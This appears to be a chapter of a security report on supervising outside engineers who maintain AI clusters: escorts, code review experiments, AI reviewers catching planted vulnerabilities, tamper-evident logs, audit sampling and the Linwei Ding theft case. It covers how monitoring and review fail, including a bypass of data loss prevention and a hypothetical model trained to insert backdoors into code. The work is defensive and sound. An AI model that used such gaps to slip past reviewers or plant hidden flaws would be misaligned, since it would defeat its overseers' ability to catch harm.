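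The cost of qualified escorts depends heavily on whether they do other work between sessions. Suppose a cloud has 200 services and one person can be qualified in five of them. The provider then needs 40 kinds of specialist. Keeping one of each on duty around the clock takes about five people per post, or 200 people in all, who would cost $40 million a year at $200,000 each. If the provider instead borrows engineers from their usual work for an hour at a time, 300 sessions a month at $100 an hour would cost $360,000 a year. These figures are invented, but the gap between them suggests that the provider should borrow experts from its product teams and postpone non-urgent repairs until the right person is at work.

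One qualified escort can supervise several foreign engineers, because finding a fault and writing the script to fix it can take a day, while checking the script may take half an hour. The case for using a foreign engineer is weaker when checking takes nearly as long as the repair, as it might with a long script or a program supplied without its source code, because someone qualified to judge a repair could sometimes do it instead.

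### Nationality and intent

An engineer's country of origin is weak evidence of intent. Most engineers in China presumably just want to do their jobs, and a foreign intelligence service can recruit a citizen of a friendly country who needs money. A company that relies on a country-based ban may become careless about everyone the ban permits.

Supporters of a ban can accept all of this, because their best argument concerns coercion. Daum, the Yale specialist in Chinese law, pointed out that an honest engineer in Shanghai may be unable to refuse a request from the Chinese security forces. Recruiting someone in another country is harder, because the security forces have to find a suitable person, approach them and risk being reported. A ban therefore makes spying harder, but not impossible.

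This argument supports a ban by location better than one by citizenship. Chinese police can question an engineer in Shanghai but not one in Seattle. They might pressure the Seattle engineer's parents in China, which is the main argument for a citizenship ban. But a citizenship ban would miss naturalised Americans with parents in China, and it would exclude Chinese citizens who left because they opposed their government.

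A location rule also suits private AI developers better than a citizenship rule, because US law generally stops them from rejecting workers for their citizenship but gives them more freedom to decide where work takes place. A developer's contract could bar the host's engineers in certain countries from maintaining the developer's machines, and require the host to report where each session began. The developer would then need a way to verify the reports, because the North Korean laptop farms have shown how easily a worker abroad can appear to be logging in from Texas.

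## Whether a supervisor with less skill can check the work

A rule that escorts must be "technically qualified" doesn't specify how much skill is enough, because that depends on what the supervisor is checking. During a repair, a supervisor may check whether the engineer is keeping to the task, whether the engineer is seeing anything they should not, whether the commands do what the engineer says, and whether the finished work contains a hidden weakness. Microsoft's escorts admitted that they could not recognise a malicious command, but they could still have checked some of the other points.

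### What each check demands

Keeping an engineer to the task takes the least skill, as long as the ticket is specific. If it lists one storage node, one service and a two-hour window, the supervisor mainly has to compare names. A command addressed to another machine is out of bounds whatever it does, and software can flag it. If the engineer says the fault has spread to a second node, a supervisor who doesn't know the product cannot judge whether that is true, but can refuse to let the engineer go further until someone approves a new ticket. If the whole ticket is "fix storage problem", it permits almost anything, and even an expert has nothing to compare the work with.

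A supervisor has to know where secrets are stored to notice an engineer looking at them. A developer's own employee may know better than an outside storage expert which folders hold checkpoints, for example, but secrets also turn up in less obvious places, such as logs and memory dumps. The supervisor also has to react at once, because ending the session doesn't make the engineer forget what they have already seen. Hiding or moving the secrets before the session is safer.

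Checking that the commands match the engineer's description normally requires someone who can read them and knows the product, since a command that is harmless on one storage system can erase data on another. Sometimes the supervisor can measure the result instead. If the engineer says that a script will free disk space without touching the checkpoints, the supervisor can record the free space and a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint file (a short code that changes if the file does) before and after the script runs. This takes less skill than reading the script, but it covers only the effects that somebody thought to measure, and it comes too late if the script deletes something that has no backup.

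A hidden weakness is the hardest thing for a reviewer to find, because there is no claim to test. A disk controller with new firmware can restart correctly, pass the manufacturer's tests and still contain a flaw that does nothing until someone exploits it. The reviewer has to imagine how an attacker could misuse the code. This takes knowledge of the product and experience in security, and even people who have both often fail.

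### Code reviewers and planted flaws

Researchers do not seem to have tested escorts or other supervisors of live repairs. The closest experiments are on *code review*, where one programmer reads another's change before it goes into use. The experimenters plant a flaw in the code and count how many reviewers report it.

The Berkeley dissertation *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection* describes an experiment in which researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven. Their results varied widely, but neither experience nor education predicted who would do well. Those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so the results may have varied partly because some people report suspected flaws more readily than others.

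Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave 146 volunteers about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays to review. Of these, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. In one version, the code put a user's text straight into a database command, a standard example in security textbooks, and 52 of 80 reviewers found the mistake. In the other, the code accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain an advantage by entering a negative number. Only 14 of 66 reviewers found that mistake, although both come from using input without checking it.

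The researchers then told everyone who had missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability, which is a stronger hint than a supervisor would normally get at work. Another 13 people found the textbook mistake and another 7 found the unchecked number, but 60 of the 146 still found nothing.

In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues tested whether instructions and checklists help reviewers find flaws. They gave 150 reviewers 160 lines of code with two flaws. The program wrote users' passwords into an error log and protected stored passwords with an outdated algorithm.

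| What reviewers received | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the outdated algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| A request to look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The request and a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The request and a 7-item checklist tailored to the code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

A short request made a very large difference, but the checklists added no benefit distinguishable from chance. More than half of the people who used the tailored list missed the password in the log, even though the list included items about these flaws. A checklist can direct a reviewer to the right place, but the reviewer still has to recognise the problem there. Checklists may well be more useful for simpler checks, such as whether a command names the right machine, but the experiment did not cover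 those.

Most reviewers don't think about security unless asked to. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional software developers and surveyed 182 more, and most did not immediately mention security as something they look for. An AI developer that wants supervisors to look for sabotage should therefore ask them to before each session. This takes almost no effort, though the reminder may become less effective after supervisors have heard it many times.

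Years of professional experience made no clear difference in the 2021 experiment, so seniority is a poor basis for choosing among engineers. Reviewers did better if they reviewed code often or usually considered vulnerabilities while programming. Everyone in these studies could program, so the results don't show whether a former soldier with brief training would do as well as an engineer. In the 2022 experiment, reviewers found the logged password more often if they spent longer on the code, and less often if they had longer interruptions. A supervisor who handles an urgent repair at night between other calls may therefore be more likely to miss a problem.

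The volunteers had little at stake, which probably lowered the scores. But they read only about 150 lines of self-contained code. A repair script can be much longer and may call programs whose source code the supervisor has never seen.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

The planted flaws in these experiments imitated honest mistakes. In 2024 an attacker deliberately added a backdoor, a secret way into a computer, to XZ Utils, free compression tools found on most Linux systems. Anyone could read the project's code, but the backdoor still reached prerelease versions of major Linux distributions (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *CyberDual*). The attacker had made honest contributions for years and needed more than two years to get the harmful change in place.

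The engineer Andres Freund found the XZ Utils backdoor by chance while investigating slow logins and errors from a memory-checking tool. These were side effects on a running machine, and people reading the code had missed their cause. Monitoring for small unexplained changes in behaviour can therefore catch what review misses, though a more careful attacker might not have slowed logins at all.

This is a single case, and it became public only because the attack failed, so we cannot tell from it how often review stops such attempts. It does cast doubt on supervisors' natural habit of looking less closely at people who have done good work for a long time. A vendor's engineer with 200 clean sessions is probably honest, but that record is weak evidence about the next session if doing all the earlier ones honestly took little effort.

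### What economists know about experts and their customers

Many customers face the same problem as the supervisor. A car owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether the mechanic had to replace the gearbox. Economists call such services *credence goods*, a term that Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973. The expert can do too little, do more than the customer needs, or charge for work that nobody did. On an AI cluster, an engineer might leave a fault half repaired, ask for administrator rights when narrower ones would be enough, or bill for hours of diagnosis that never happened.

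Experts appear to adjust their behavior to how much the customer knows. In a field experiment in Athens, published in 2013, taxi drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed unfamiliar with the city. Engineers who learn that their supervisor never questions a command could similarly take advantage of that. A developer could make it harder for them to predict how closely their work will be checked by occasionally sending a specialist in place of the usual supervisor, without announcing it.

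In a 2006 survey of the theory, Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer showed that, under certain assumptions, competition keeps experts honest if there is either *liability* or *verifiability*. Liability means the expert has to solve the customer's problem. Verifiability means the customer can see which treatment the expert provided, though not whether it was the right one. When Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter tested this in a laboratory experiment in 2011, liability had a large effect and verifiability only a small one. Letting experts build a reputation also made little difference. This is discouraging for anyone who relies on watching sessions, because an escort who sees every command but can't judge it has only verifiability.

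Liability has limits even in a setting that favours it. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) simulated a market in which language models played both the customers and the experts. When experts were liable, meaning they had to solve the customer's problem, every customer was willing to approach one. The repairs worked, but the experts overcharged for them unless the researchers had given the experts a dislike of unequal outcomes.

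Liability works for repairs on an AI cluster when the failure eventually becomes visible. If a repaired storage node loses data again next week, the developer can refuse to pay the vendor or make it repeat the work. But if an engineer has copied the weights or left a backdoor, the developer may never find out. Even if it does, the loss could far exceed what the vendor can pay, and vendors often cap their liability by contract. Liability also assumes that the expert wants the customer's money, and an engineer who works for a foreign intelligence service would not mind losing the fee. It still gives the vendor a reason to supervise its own staff, who understand one another's work better than the developer does. But it also gives the vendor a reason to hide incidents, so a contract should penalise late reporting more heavily than the incident itself.

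A second opinion suits the problem better, because it can work even if the harm never becomes visible. An engineer who expects another specialist to examine the script has to fool someone with similar knowledge. The review adds delay, though, and teaches one more outsider how the cluster works. A specialist who reviews only the script and a description of the fault learns less about the cluster than one who joins the session.

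The third remedy is to separate diagnosis from repair, as many countries do when they stop doctors from selling the drugs they prescribe. This removes the motive to recommend unnecessary work. It also improves security because neither person needs all the access rights. The diagnosing engineer can read logs and tests without being able to change anything, and the person making the repair needs access only to the parts involved. Microsoft's escort system had this separation in form, but the escort pasted commands that somebody else had written. The separation protects the developer only if the person making the repair understands the proposed repair well enough to refuse it. Separation is also slow for faults that engineers can find only by changing something and watching what happens.

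### Preparing the work so that less skill is needed

A developer can ask experts to check a repair in advance, when nobody is waiting for it. They might spend a week testing a script that replaces a failed disk and searching it for hidden weaknesses, then store its digital fingerprint. If a disk fails at three in the morning, the supervisor or a program only has to confirm that the fingerprint matches and that the script will run on the right machine, which requires no knowledge of storage.

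Standard procedures also reduce honest mistakes. In *Mitigating human error in the SP*, a message on a mailing list for network engineers, Downs (2010) claimed that standard configurations and templates had solved 98% of a company's problem with human error. The company required a manager's approval for any exception. The figure is one practitioner's estimate, and it concerns mistakes, not attacks.

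Scripts do not cover every repair, because new faults have no script yet. A script that safely deletes old logs becomes dangerous if the engineer can choose which folder it empties, so the experts have to restrict the settings as well as the code. The scripts also need maintenance, and anyone who can change an approved script can affect every repair that uses it, so these changes are a good use of dual authorization.

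For repairs without a script, the engineer can first run the commands on a copy of the system that contains no real weights or user data. In *Understanding and Dealing with Operator Mistakes in Internet Services* (2004), Nagaraja, Oliveira and colleagues observed people operating a realistic online auction service. The mistakes included wrong settings and misdiagnosed faults. The researchers then built a system to validate operators' work, which detected 66% of the mistakes they had observed.

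Automated testing can also expose deliberate harm. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) describes Lily, a tool that runs a changed program on many generated inputs and looks for suspicious behaviour. Its developers tested it on 63 backdoored changes and releases, some real and some created for the purpose. Lily detected the backdoor in 90% of runs on individual changes and 83% of runs on complete releases, with few false alarms. It found every backdoor at least once in 20 runs, so repeating the test helps. Detection rates were much lower for some programs, partly because their test set-ups were old and incomplete.

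A rehearsal is less reliable the more the copy differs from the real system. A repair that worked on the copy may behave differently when thousands of accelerators are running or a disk is about to fail. Rehearsing a firmware change requires spare hardware of the same model. Building a realistic copy of a storage system might take longer than the repair, so a developer has to keep one ready, and it will probably do that only for its most important equipment.

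### Explanations that a supervisor can test

Experiments suggest that asking the engineer for a plain explanation of each command does little good on its own. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 86 Python programmers saw short functions, each with an AI-written statement in code about what the function's output should be. The programmers accepted 74% of the true statements but rejected only 49% of the false ones. They were about equally confident in both cases, at roughly 4 on a scale up to 5.

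Some of the statements came with a comment in plain English. Accurate comments did not significantly improve the programmers' judgement. When a comment left out part of the statement, programmers were less accurate than with a complete comment and more confident than with no comment. Programmers who wrongly accepted a false statement took about 97 seconds on average, while those who spotted the error took 123. A supervisor should expect incomplete explanations from a dishonest engineer, and sometimes from an honest one in a hurry.

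Common sense does not seem to make up for being unable to program. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked marketing and sales staff to find faults in an AI's data analyses, working only from plain-language descriptions. Despite the offer of a bonus for the best performers and repeated warnings that the AI often made mistakes, the participants missed serious flaws, including some that required no technical knowledge to spot. They noticed explicit errors more often than omissions.

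Presenting the analysis in numbered steps helped people notice one obvious mistake, in which the AI had to test a range of prices but tested only one. With the steps, 8 of 9 people noticed it, compared with 5 of 10 who read ordinary paragraphs. When alternatives were added to each step, only 4 of 9 noticed. One survey had only 10 people and the other 18, so this is no more than a hint that supervisors benefit from short steps with little else on the page.

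An explanation is more useful as a prediction that software can test. Before the repair, the engineer might write that the script will restart one service, change three files in one folder and open no network connections. Monitoring software then compares the prediction with what happens, first on the copy and then on the real machine. If a fourth file changes, the supervisor stops the session without needing to know what the file does. An expert has to decide in advance which effects the software records. Even if the prediction comes true, the three files the engineer was supposed to change could still contain a weakness.

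### What AI reviewers catch

AI models can read code in seconds and have information on more products than any human escort, but they did poorly in early measurements. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) found that a review feature from GitHub, the code-hosting company, often missed critical vulnerabilities and mostly commented on style and typos. The feature missed even the textbook database mistake that most of the human reviewers had found in 2021.

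Newer reviewers are agents that can explore the project, run the code and correct it. Yang and colleagues had AI attackers plant working vulnerabilities in maintenance work on 14 widely used software libraries, which produced 1,088 valid attacks. They gave each attack to three AI reviewers, then ran the attacker's exploit on the reviewed code. Claude Sonnet 5 caught 85% of the attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 88% and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol 91%.

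These averages combine short and long reviews, which had very different results. When reviewers had to search through 50 to 199 successive changes, attacks survived 17% to 24% of the time, depending on the reviewer. On 143 of these attacks, Sonnet 5 caught 80% when it saw the whole history and 90% when it saw only the relevant changes and those that depended on them. A supervisor could therefore have the AI review a repair in small pieces, though somebody must also review how the pieces fit together.

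Sonnet 5 wrote no test of its own in 60% of the reviews where it missed the attack, compared with 27% of those where it caught it. Running the project's existing tests did not help. Suspicion may partly explain the difference in test-writing, since a reviewer that already suspects something has more reason to test it. Even so, an AI that can try out the engineer's script on a copy is probably a better assistant than one that only reads it.

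Yang and colleagues did not measure how often the reviewers rejected harmless changes, but Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) did so for their own reviewer, PRGuard, in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*. PRGuard wrongly blocked 4 or 5 of 50 harmless changes, depending on which model ran it. If the same rate applied to the 300 sessions a month used in earlier estimates, there would be 24 to 30 false alarms a month. At half an hour each, these would take an expert 12 to 15 hours, which a large company can easily staff. The harmless changes in the test concerned security-sensitive code, so the rate for routine repairs could be quite different.

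All these measurements concern software source code. No one seems to have published measurements of how well AI reviewers judge live repair commands on a cluster. A vendor's firmware also often comes without source code for them to read.

### Why two reviewers catch less than the formula predicts

A developer can combine reviewers, whether they are people, AI models or one of each. Suppose that one catches a share *a* of harmful changes and another catches a share *b*. The first misses 1 − *a* and the second misses 1 − *b*. If their misses have nothing to do with each other, both miss the same change with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), so together they catch

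1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

Reviewers who were asked to consider security found the logged password 46% of the time. If reviewers miss problems independently, two with that catch rate would together catch about 71% of problems (1 − 0.54 × 0.54), and three would catch 84%.

But reviewers usually miss some of the same things. They may have had the same training, or some flaws may be hard for everyone to spot. In the CyberDual tests, Sonnet 5 caught 85% of the attacks. GPT-6-Sol caught 91% overall but only 69% of those Sonnet 5 had missed. The formula's *b* therefore has to be the second reviewer's catch rate on the first one's misses. Using 69% instead of 91% lowers the predicted joint catch rate from 98.65% to about 95% (1 − 0.15 × 0.31). Out of 1,000 attacks, about 47 would get past both reviewers, rather than 14. With all three reviewers, about 2 of the 1,088 attacks would go undetected if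 the reviewers' misses were independent, but Yang and colleagues counted 28.

Adding a reviewer still helped a great deal. A developer should choose the second reviewer that best catches what the first one misses, even if another candidate has a higher overall score. On one type of attack, the two Claude models missed mostly the same cases, which is a reason to use models from different companies. But an AI developer that does this may have to show a rival's model how its own cluster works. It could avoid that by running a model with published weights on its own machines.

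The same reasoning favours a second human expert from another employer, who has less reason to hide the first one's mistakes. But if both learned the product from the same manual, they may still share its errors. The second expert should see the script before hearing the first one's opinion, because a reviewer who already knows that opinion tends to agree with it.

A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If one reviewer wrongly flags 8% of harmless repairs and another flags 10%, and their errors are unrelated, at least one of them will flag 1 − 0.92 × 0.90, or about 17%. At 300 sessions a month, that is about 52 interruptions. The developer could reduce this number by stopping a repair only when both reviewers object, but it would then catch fewer attacks than either reviewer would alone.

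### When the human cannot judge the AI's verdict

A supervisor who doesn't understand a script can't tell whether the AI has understood it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. People can miss a problem because the system did not flag it, or act on bad advice because they assume the system knows better.

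There is some evidence from medicine of how this affects professionals. *AI Consilium* (2026), a study of AI second opinions for doctors, cites a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. An older study cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that less experienced physicians were more likely to revise their first diagnosis when a computer system disagreed. This helps when the system is right, but it also means that the people who most need the AI's help are the least likely to correct it.

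Expertise offers some protection against automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine of the studies it collected and no sign of it in four. The evidence for it was much weaker when participants were experts doing their usual kind of work. Microsoft's escorts had no usual kind of work, because their sessions varied so much.

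An AI reviewer can block a harmful change without correctly identifying what is wrong with it. Chen and colleagues tested CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, on 31 harmful changes. It blocked 24 but correctly named the vulnerability in only 16. It did worst on the 14 changes where the flaw was a missing safety check, blocking 9 and correctly explaining 3. PRGuard, the researchers' own tool, blocked 22 of the 31 changes and named the vulnerability in 22. The comparison may favour PRGuard, because an earlier version of it had discovered 12 of the 31 cases.

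If the AI correctly blocks a script but gives the wrong reason, an unskilled supervisor can end up approving the script with the real problem still in it. Suppose the AI flags an exposed password, when the real problem is a missing check on who may use a new account. The engineer removes the password and resubmits the script, and the supervisor approves it because the flagged problem is gone. In 79% of the attacks that GPT-6-Sol missed in the CyberDual tests, it had rejected the attack but then repaired the wrong code.

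Reassurance from another source can also mislead the AI. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that AI auditors given reports from conventional code-analysis software tended to accept its guarantees of safety without checking, and concluded that such guarantees need more scrutiny than alarms do. An engineer's own comments may influence an AI reviewer in a similar way, so the reviewer should examine the commands before it sees the engineer's account of them.

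A supervisor who can't weigh the AI's reasons can still follow rules about its verdicts. If the AI objects, the repair stops until an expert has looked at it, even if the engineer offers a corrected version. If the AI approves, the supervisor still checks the ticket, the machine names and the predicted effects. The supervisor does not count as a second reviewer of the code. Repairs that could expose weights or are hard to undo go to a human expert whatever the AI concludes. In an emergency this would mean waking someone up, so the developer needs to choose that person beforehand.

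Practice sessions with planted commands can test the supervisor and the AI together. The developer could make the AI approve a harmful command and see whether the supervisor notices that the command targets the wrong machine. In other sessions, the developer could make the AI object to a harmless command and see whether the supervisor calls the expert or lets an impatient engineer talk them out of calling.

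## Session records, logs and audits

With a record of the session, a company can still find a harmful command that the supervisor missed during a repair. The record can also show that an honest engineer did not cause a fault.

### What a session leaves behind

The gateway an engineer connects through can save every typed command and its text output. Text takes up little space and is easy to search, so an auditor can quickly list every session in which someone copied a file. If the engineer runs a script, the gateway also has to save a copy of it, because the script may have changed by the time the auditor reads it.

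Screen video captures work in graphical tools, which involve few typed commands, but it is slow to review. If 300 sessions a month last two hours each, they produce 600 hours of video, which would take nearly four full-time employees to watch at normal speed.

The machine can record which account opened which file. On a storage node this produces an enormous number of entries, because training reads and writes files constantly. An administrator can also read the disk directly, beneath the file system, and leave no entry for any particular file. Network equipment records which machines exchanged data, when, and how much. It usually can't show the contents, but a transfer of two terabytes to an unfamiliar machine is suspicious even without them. The approval system keeps the ticket, the approver's name and the expiry time.

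These records are most useful in combination. Suppose a ticket permits an engineer to restart one service, and the typed commands look normal. But the file record shows that a script opened a checkpoint, and the network record shows a large transfer a minute later. An auditor who can't read the script still knows that a restart requires neither. Such comparisons require the machines' clocks to agree and every record from a session to have the same session number.

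Logs record the account that ran a command, which may not identify the person responsible. In an escorted session, commands run under the escort's account, so the log attributes the engineer's commands to the escort unless it records both people, as the Defense Department now requires. If a whole team shares one password, as Opexus's staff reportedly did, the log cannot show which of them acted.

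A session log can list the files an engineer opened, so the developer can see what the engineer may have learned. It cannot show what the engineer remembers about a cluster and could describe to a new employer, or whether the engineer used a phone to record the screen.

### Making records hard to alter

An administrator who can change a machine can normally erase its log, and Muneeb Akhter allegedly looked for a way to do this. The basic defence is to have the machine send each log entry immediately to another system, which different people administer. An intruder can then stop new entries but cannot erase those already sent. The receiving system should raise an alarm when a machine stops sending entries.

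The receiving system can also use append-only storage, which accepts new entries but blocks changes and deletions until a set date. This protects the logs from most of the log system's administrators, though perhaps not from someone who can replace the storage software or destroy the disks.

A *hash chain* makes changes detectable even if nothing prevents them. A hash function *H* turns any data into a short fingerprint, and finding different data with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. For entry number *i*, the log software calculates

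*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ).

Each fingerprint therefore depends on all the entries before it. If someone alters entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. Somebody who controls the whole log could recalculate the chain from entry 500 onwards, so the log's owner has to give the latest fingerprint to an outsider at regular intervals. If a hosting provider sends its customer a fingerprint every hour, the provider cannot secretly rewrite anything older than the last one sent. But a hash chain cannot reveal entries that were false when they were recorded, or events that the machine never recorded.

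Microsoft combines several of these methods. It says in its *Audit logging and monitoring overview* that its collection tools do not allow irreversible changes to the original records. Only a few members of its security team manage the logs, and they need just-in-time approval for administrative access. Microsoft also sells an append-only ledger that runs inside isolated hardware, and says that even its own staff cannot override it. For European customers, Microsoft advertises Data Guardian, a service in which staff in Europe approve remote access by its engineers and watch it live, while a tamper-evident ledger records each access. Microsoft says where these staff live, but not whether they understand the commands any better than the digital escorts did.

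### Logs that a host shows its customers

A host's internal logs don't help an AI developer that can't read them. Google offers its cloud customers a partial view called Access Transparency. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Transparency*, the service records what Google's personnel do when they access a customer's data, while the ordinary audit logs record what the customer's own staff do.

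Each entry in Google Cloud's Access Transparency logs records the resource, the action, the time and the reason. According to *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs*, it also records the employee's job family, their employer, the country of their office and the country they connected from. A developer whose contract prohibits maintenance from certain countries can check every entry against the contract and set an automatic alert for violations, but still has to trust Google's location information. When an AI support agent does the work, the entry identifies the agent as AI and lists no country.

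Some fields are less informative than they seem. An entry marked as a data read means the employee had permission to read customer data, not that they read it. If Google started the work itself to investigate a technical problem, the customer doesn't get the internal ticket number and has nothing to check the stated reason against.

Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists the cases that produce no entry at all:

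- The law forbids Google to tell the customer.
- The customer gave the Google employee access through its own permission settings. The ordinary audit logs then cover the work, if the customer has switched them on.
- The access does not target customer data, as when an employee calculates the average size of records across many customers.
- The employee sees only resource names, such as those of machines or storage buckets.
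- The access comes from Google's standard automated systems.

For an AI developer, the exclusions for untargeted access and automated systems are probably the most important. Untargeted access could include platform repairs, which may also be exempt from Access Approval. A hostile engineer could also try to hide a harmful change in an automated system. Google says that several parties review such code for security and privacy before it runs, so the customer relies on a review it cannot see. Resource names can also be sensitive, since an outsider who sees a bucket named after an unreleased model learns where to look for that model.

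The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a non-profit research group, rates cloud security products against known methods of attack. In *GCP access_transparency*, it rates Google Cloud's Access Transparency "minimal" for detecting abuse of a trusted relationship, but says the product's logs may expose malicious access through a Google employee's compromised account.

According to Microsoft, its Customer Lockbox log shows when an engineer requested access and whether the customer approved the request, refused it or let it expire. A developer that approves a request cannot tell from this log which commands the engineer then ran.

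### How many sessions to audit

Few companies can have an expert read every session, so auditors usually take a sample. Suppose they pick a random share *f* of sessions and recognise a bad one with probability *d*. A single bad session gets caught only if they both pick it and recognise it, which has probability *fd*. It escapes with probability 1 − *fd*. If a contractor carries out *m* bad sessions and the auditors' successes are independent, all of them escape with probability (1 − *fd*)^*m*, so the chance of catching at least one is

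1 − (1 − *fd*)^*m*.

The table is based on an assumed 300 sessions a month and half an hour per audit. The 60% recognition rate is a guess, close to the 61% of code reviewers who found an outdated password algorithm when asked to look for security problems.

| Share audited | Auditor recognises a bad session | Work per month | Chance of catching one bad session | Chance of catching at least one of ten |
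|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 7.5 hours | 3% | 26% |
| 5% | 90% | 7.5 hours | 4.5% | 37% |
| 20% | 60% | 30 hours | 12% | 72% |
| 100% | 60% | 150 hours | 60% | Over 99% |
| 100% | 90% | 150 hours | 90% | Over 99% |

Auditing a small sample of sessions works tolerably against people who misbehave repeatedly, such as an agency that bills for work it never did, but is nearly useless against a thief who needs only one session. Even if the company audits every session, an auditor who recognises 60% of bad sessions has a 40% chance of missing the thief's. An auditor has more time than an escort and can look things up, but still needs to understand the product.

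The figures for ten sessions are also too high. A contractor who has found a trick will probably use it again, and an auditor who doesn't recognise it the first time may never do so. Suppose the auditor either always recognises the trick, with probability *d*, or never does. The chance of catching the contractor is then *d*(1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*). For a contractor with ten bad sessions, this lowers the chance only from 26% to 24% if 5% of sessions are audited. If every session is audited, the chance drops from over 99% to 60%, and it stays at 60% however many bad sessions there are. A company that audits everything would gain more from a second auditor with different experience than from a second look by the same one.

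Better targeting takes no extra audit time. If only 30 of the 300 sessions can reach model weights, an auditor with time for 15 could review 12 of those and 3 of the rest. The chance of catching a single bad session among the 30 rises from 3% to 24%. For the other sessions it falls below 1%, which is acceptable only if they cannot reach anything valuable. The random selection should happen after the session ends, so that nobody can find out beforehand whether it will be audited.

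A company can estimate *d* by planting harmful sessions, as it would to test supervisors, but it needs many of them. If auditors recognise 12 of 20, the best estimate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 36% and 81%.

### Linwei Ding's uploads

The Google trade-secrets case is the best public evidence of how long copying can go unnoticed. Linwei Ding, an employee rather than a contractor, wrote software for Google's AI supercomputers and had permission to see the confidential information he took.

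According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), Google logged employees' file transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox, and used *data loss prevention* software, which checks for confidential data leaving a network. It also compared where people scanned their badges with where they logged in, and both automated tools and human analysts regularly examined these records.

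Ding uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account from May 21, 2022, to May 2, 2023. He copied text from Google's files into the Notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. In *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, the Justice Department alleged that this got him past the data loss prevention software. It may have worked because such software often recognises a protected file by its label or fingerprint, and a newly made PDF has neither. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files, and the department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* raised the number to more than 1,000.

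On December 2, 2023, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and Google noticed within six days. He told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. On December 8 he signed a statement that he had deleted every copy. Google did not discover his earlier uploads at that point, although its logs had recorded them.

Google found Ding's uploads around December 29, after learning that he had presented his own company to investors in Beijing the month before. It suspended his access, locked his laptop and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024), found the uploads while searching his network history. By then the first upload was 19 months old and the last was nearly 8 months old. Camera footage also showed another employee scanning Ding's badge on days when he was in China.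 The badge log had recorded the scans correctly but did not identify who was holding the badge, so someone had to watch the video to find out.

The delay after December 8 caused further harm. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on December 26, so the download came after he signed the statement. He had also booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7, 2024, and the FBI searched his home on January 6. A search of his whole history on December 8 would probably have exposed him before the download.

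In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit China's government. The theft convictions stand. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", so a better-organised thief might have stayed hidden for longer.

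A similar theft of weights should stand out more in network records because of its size. But Google owned all the logs it needed. If a hosting provider's contractor had copied the files on rented machines, the developer would have had to ask the host to search its logs, and might not have known to ask.

### The cost of finding out late

Detection delay is the time between a harmful act and its discovery. A developer can stop a data theft only if this delay is shorter than the transfer time. A two-terabyte checkpoint takes about 27 minutes to copy over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection, so a weekly or even daily audit comes too late. The audit can still identify the thief, prevent the next theft and show which secrets the developer needs to change.

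The loss from sabotage usually grows the longer it goes undetected. Suppose a contractor corrupts a training run on 10,000 accelerators that cost $2 an hour each. Going back to the last uncorrupted checkpoint wastes about $1.4 million if the developer notices after three days, and $14.4 million after 30. If the developer deletes checkpoints after two weeks, no uncorrupted checkpoint remains by day 30 and the run has to start again.

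Sabotage is much harder to undo once a model has been released. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding model that Chinese operatives have secretly trained to insert vulnerabilities into American software. Its developer finds out nine months after release. The developer can withdraw the model, but every system updated with its code during those months may contain vulnerabilities. This is why an audit before release is more useful than the same audit afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs and insider-threat programmes for AI infrastructure.

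Delays in detection also determine how long a company should keep its logs. Microsoft keeps most of its internal audit data for 90 days in one storage system and 180 days in another. If Google had kept its records for only 180 days, the search on December 29, 2023 would have gone back only to early July and missed all the uploads, which ended in May. Command logs are small enough to keep for several years. Video takes more storage, so a company might keep it only for sessions that could access model weights.

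### Automated detection of misuse

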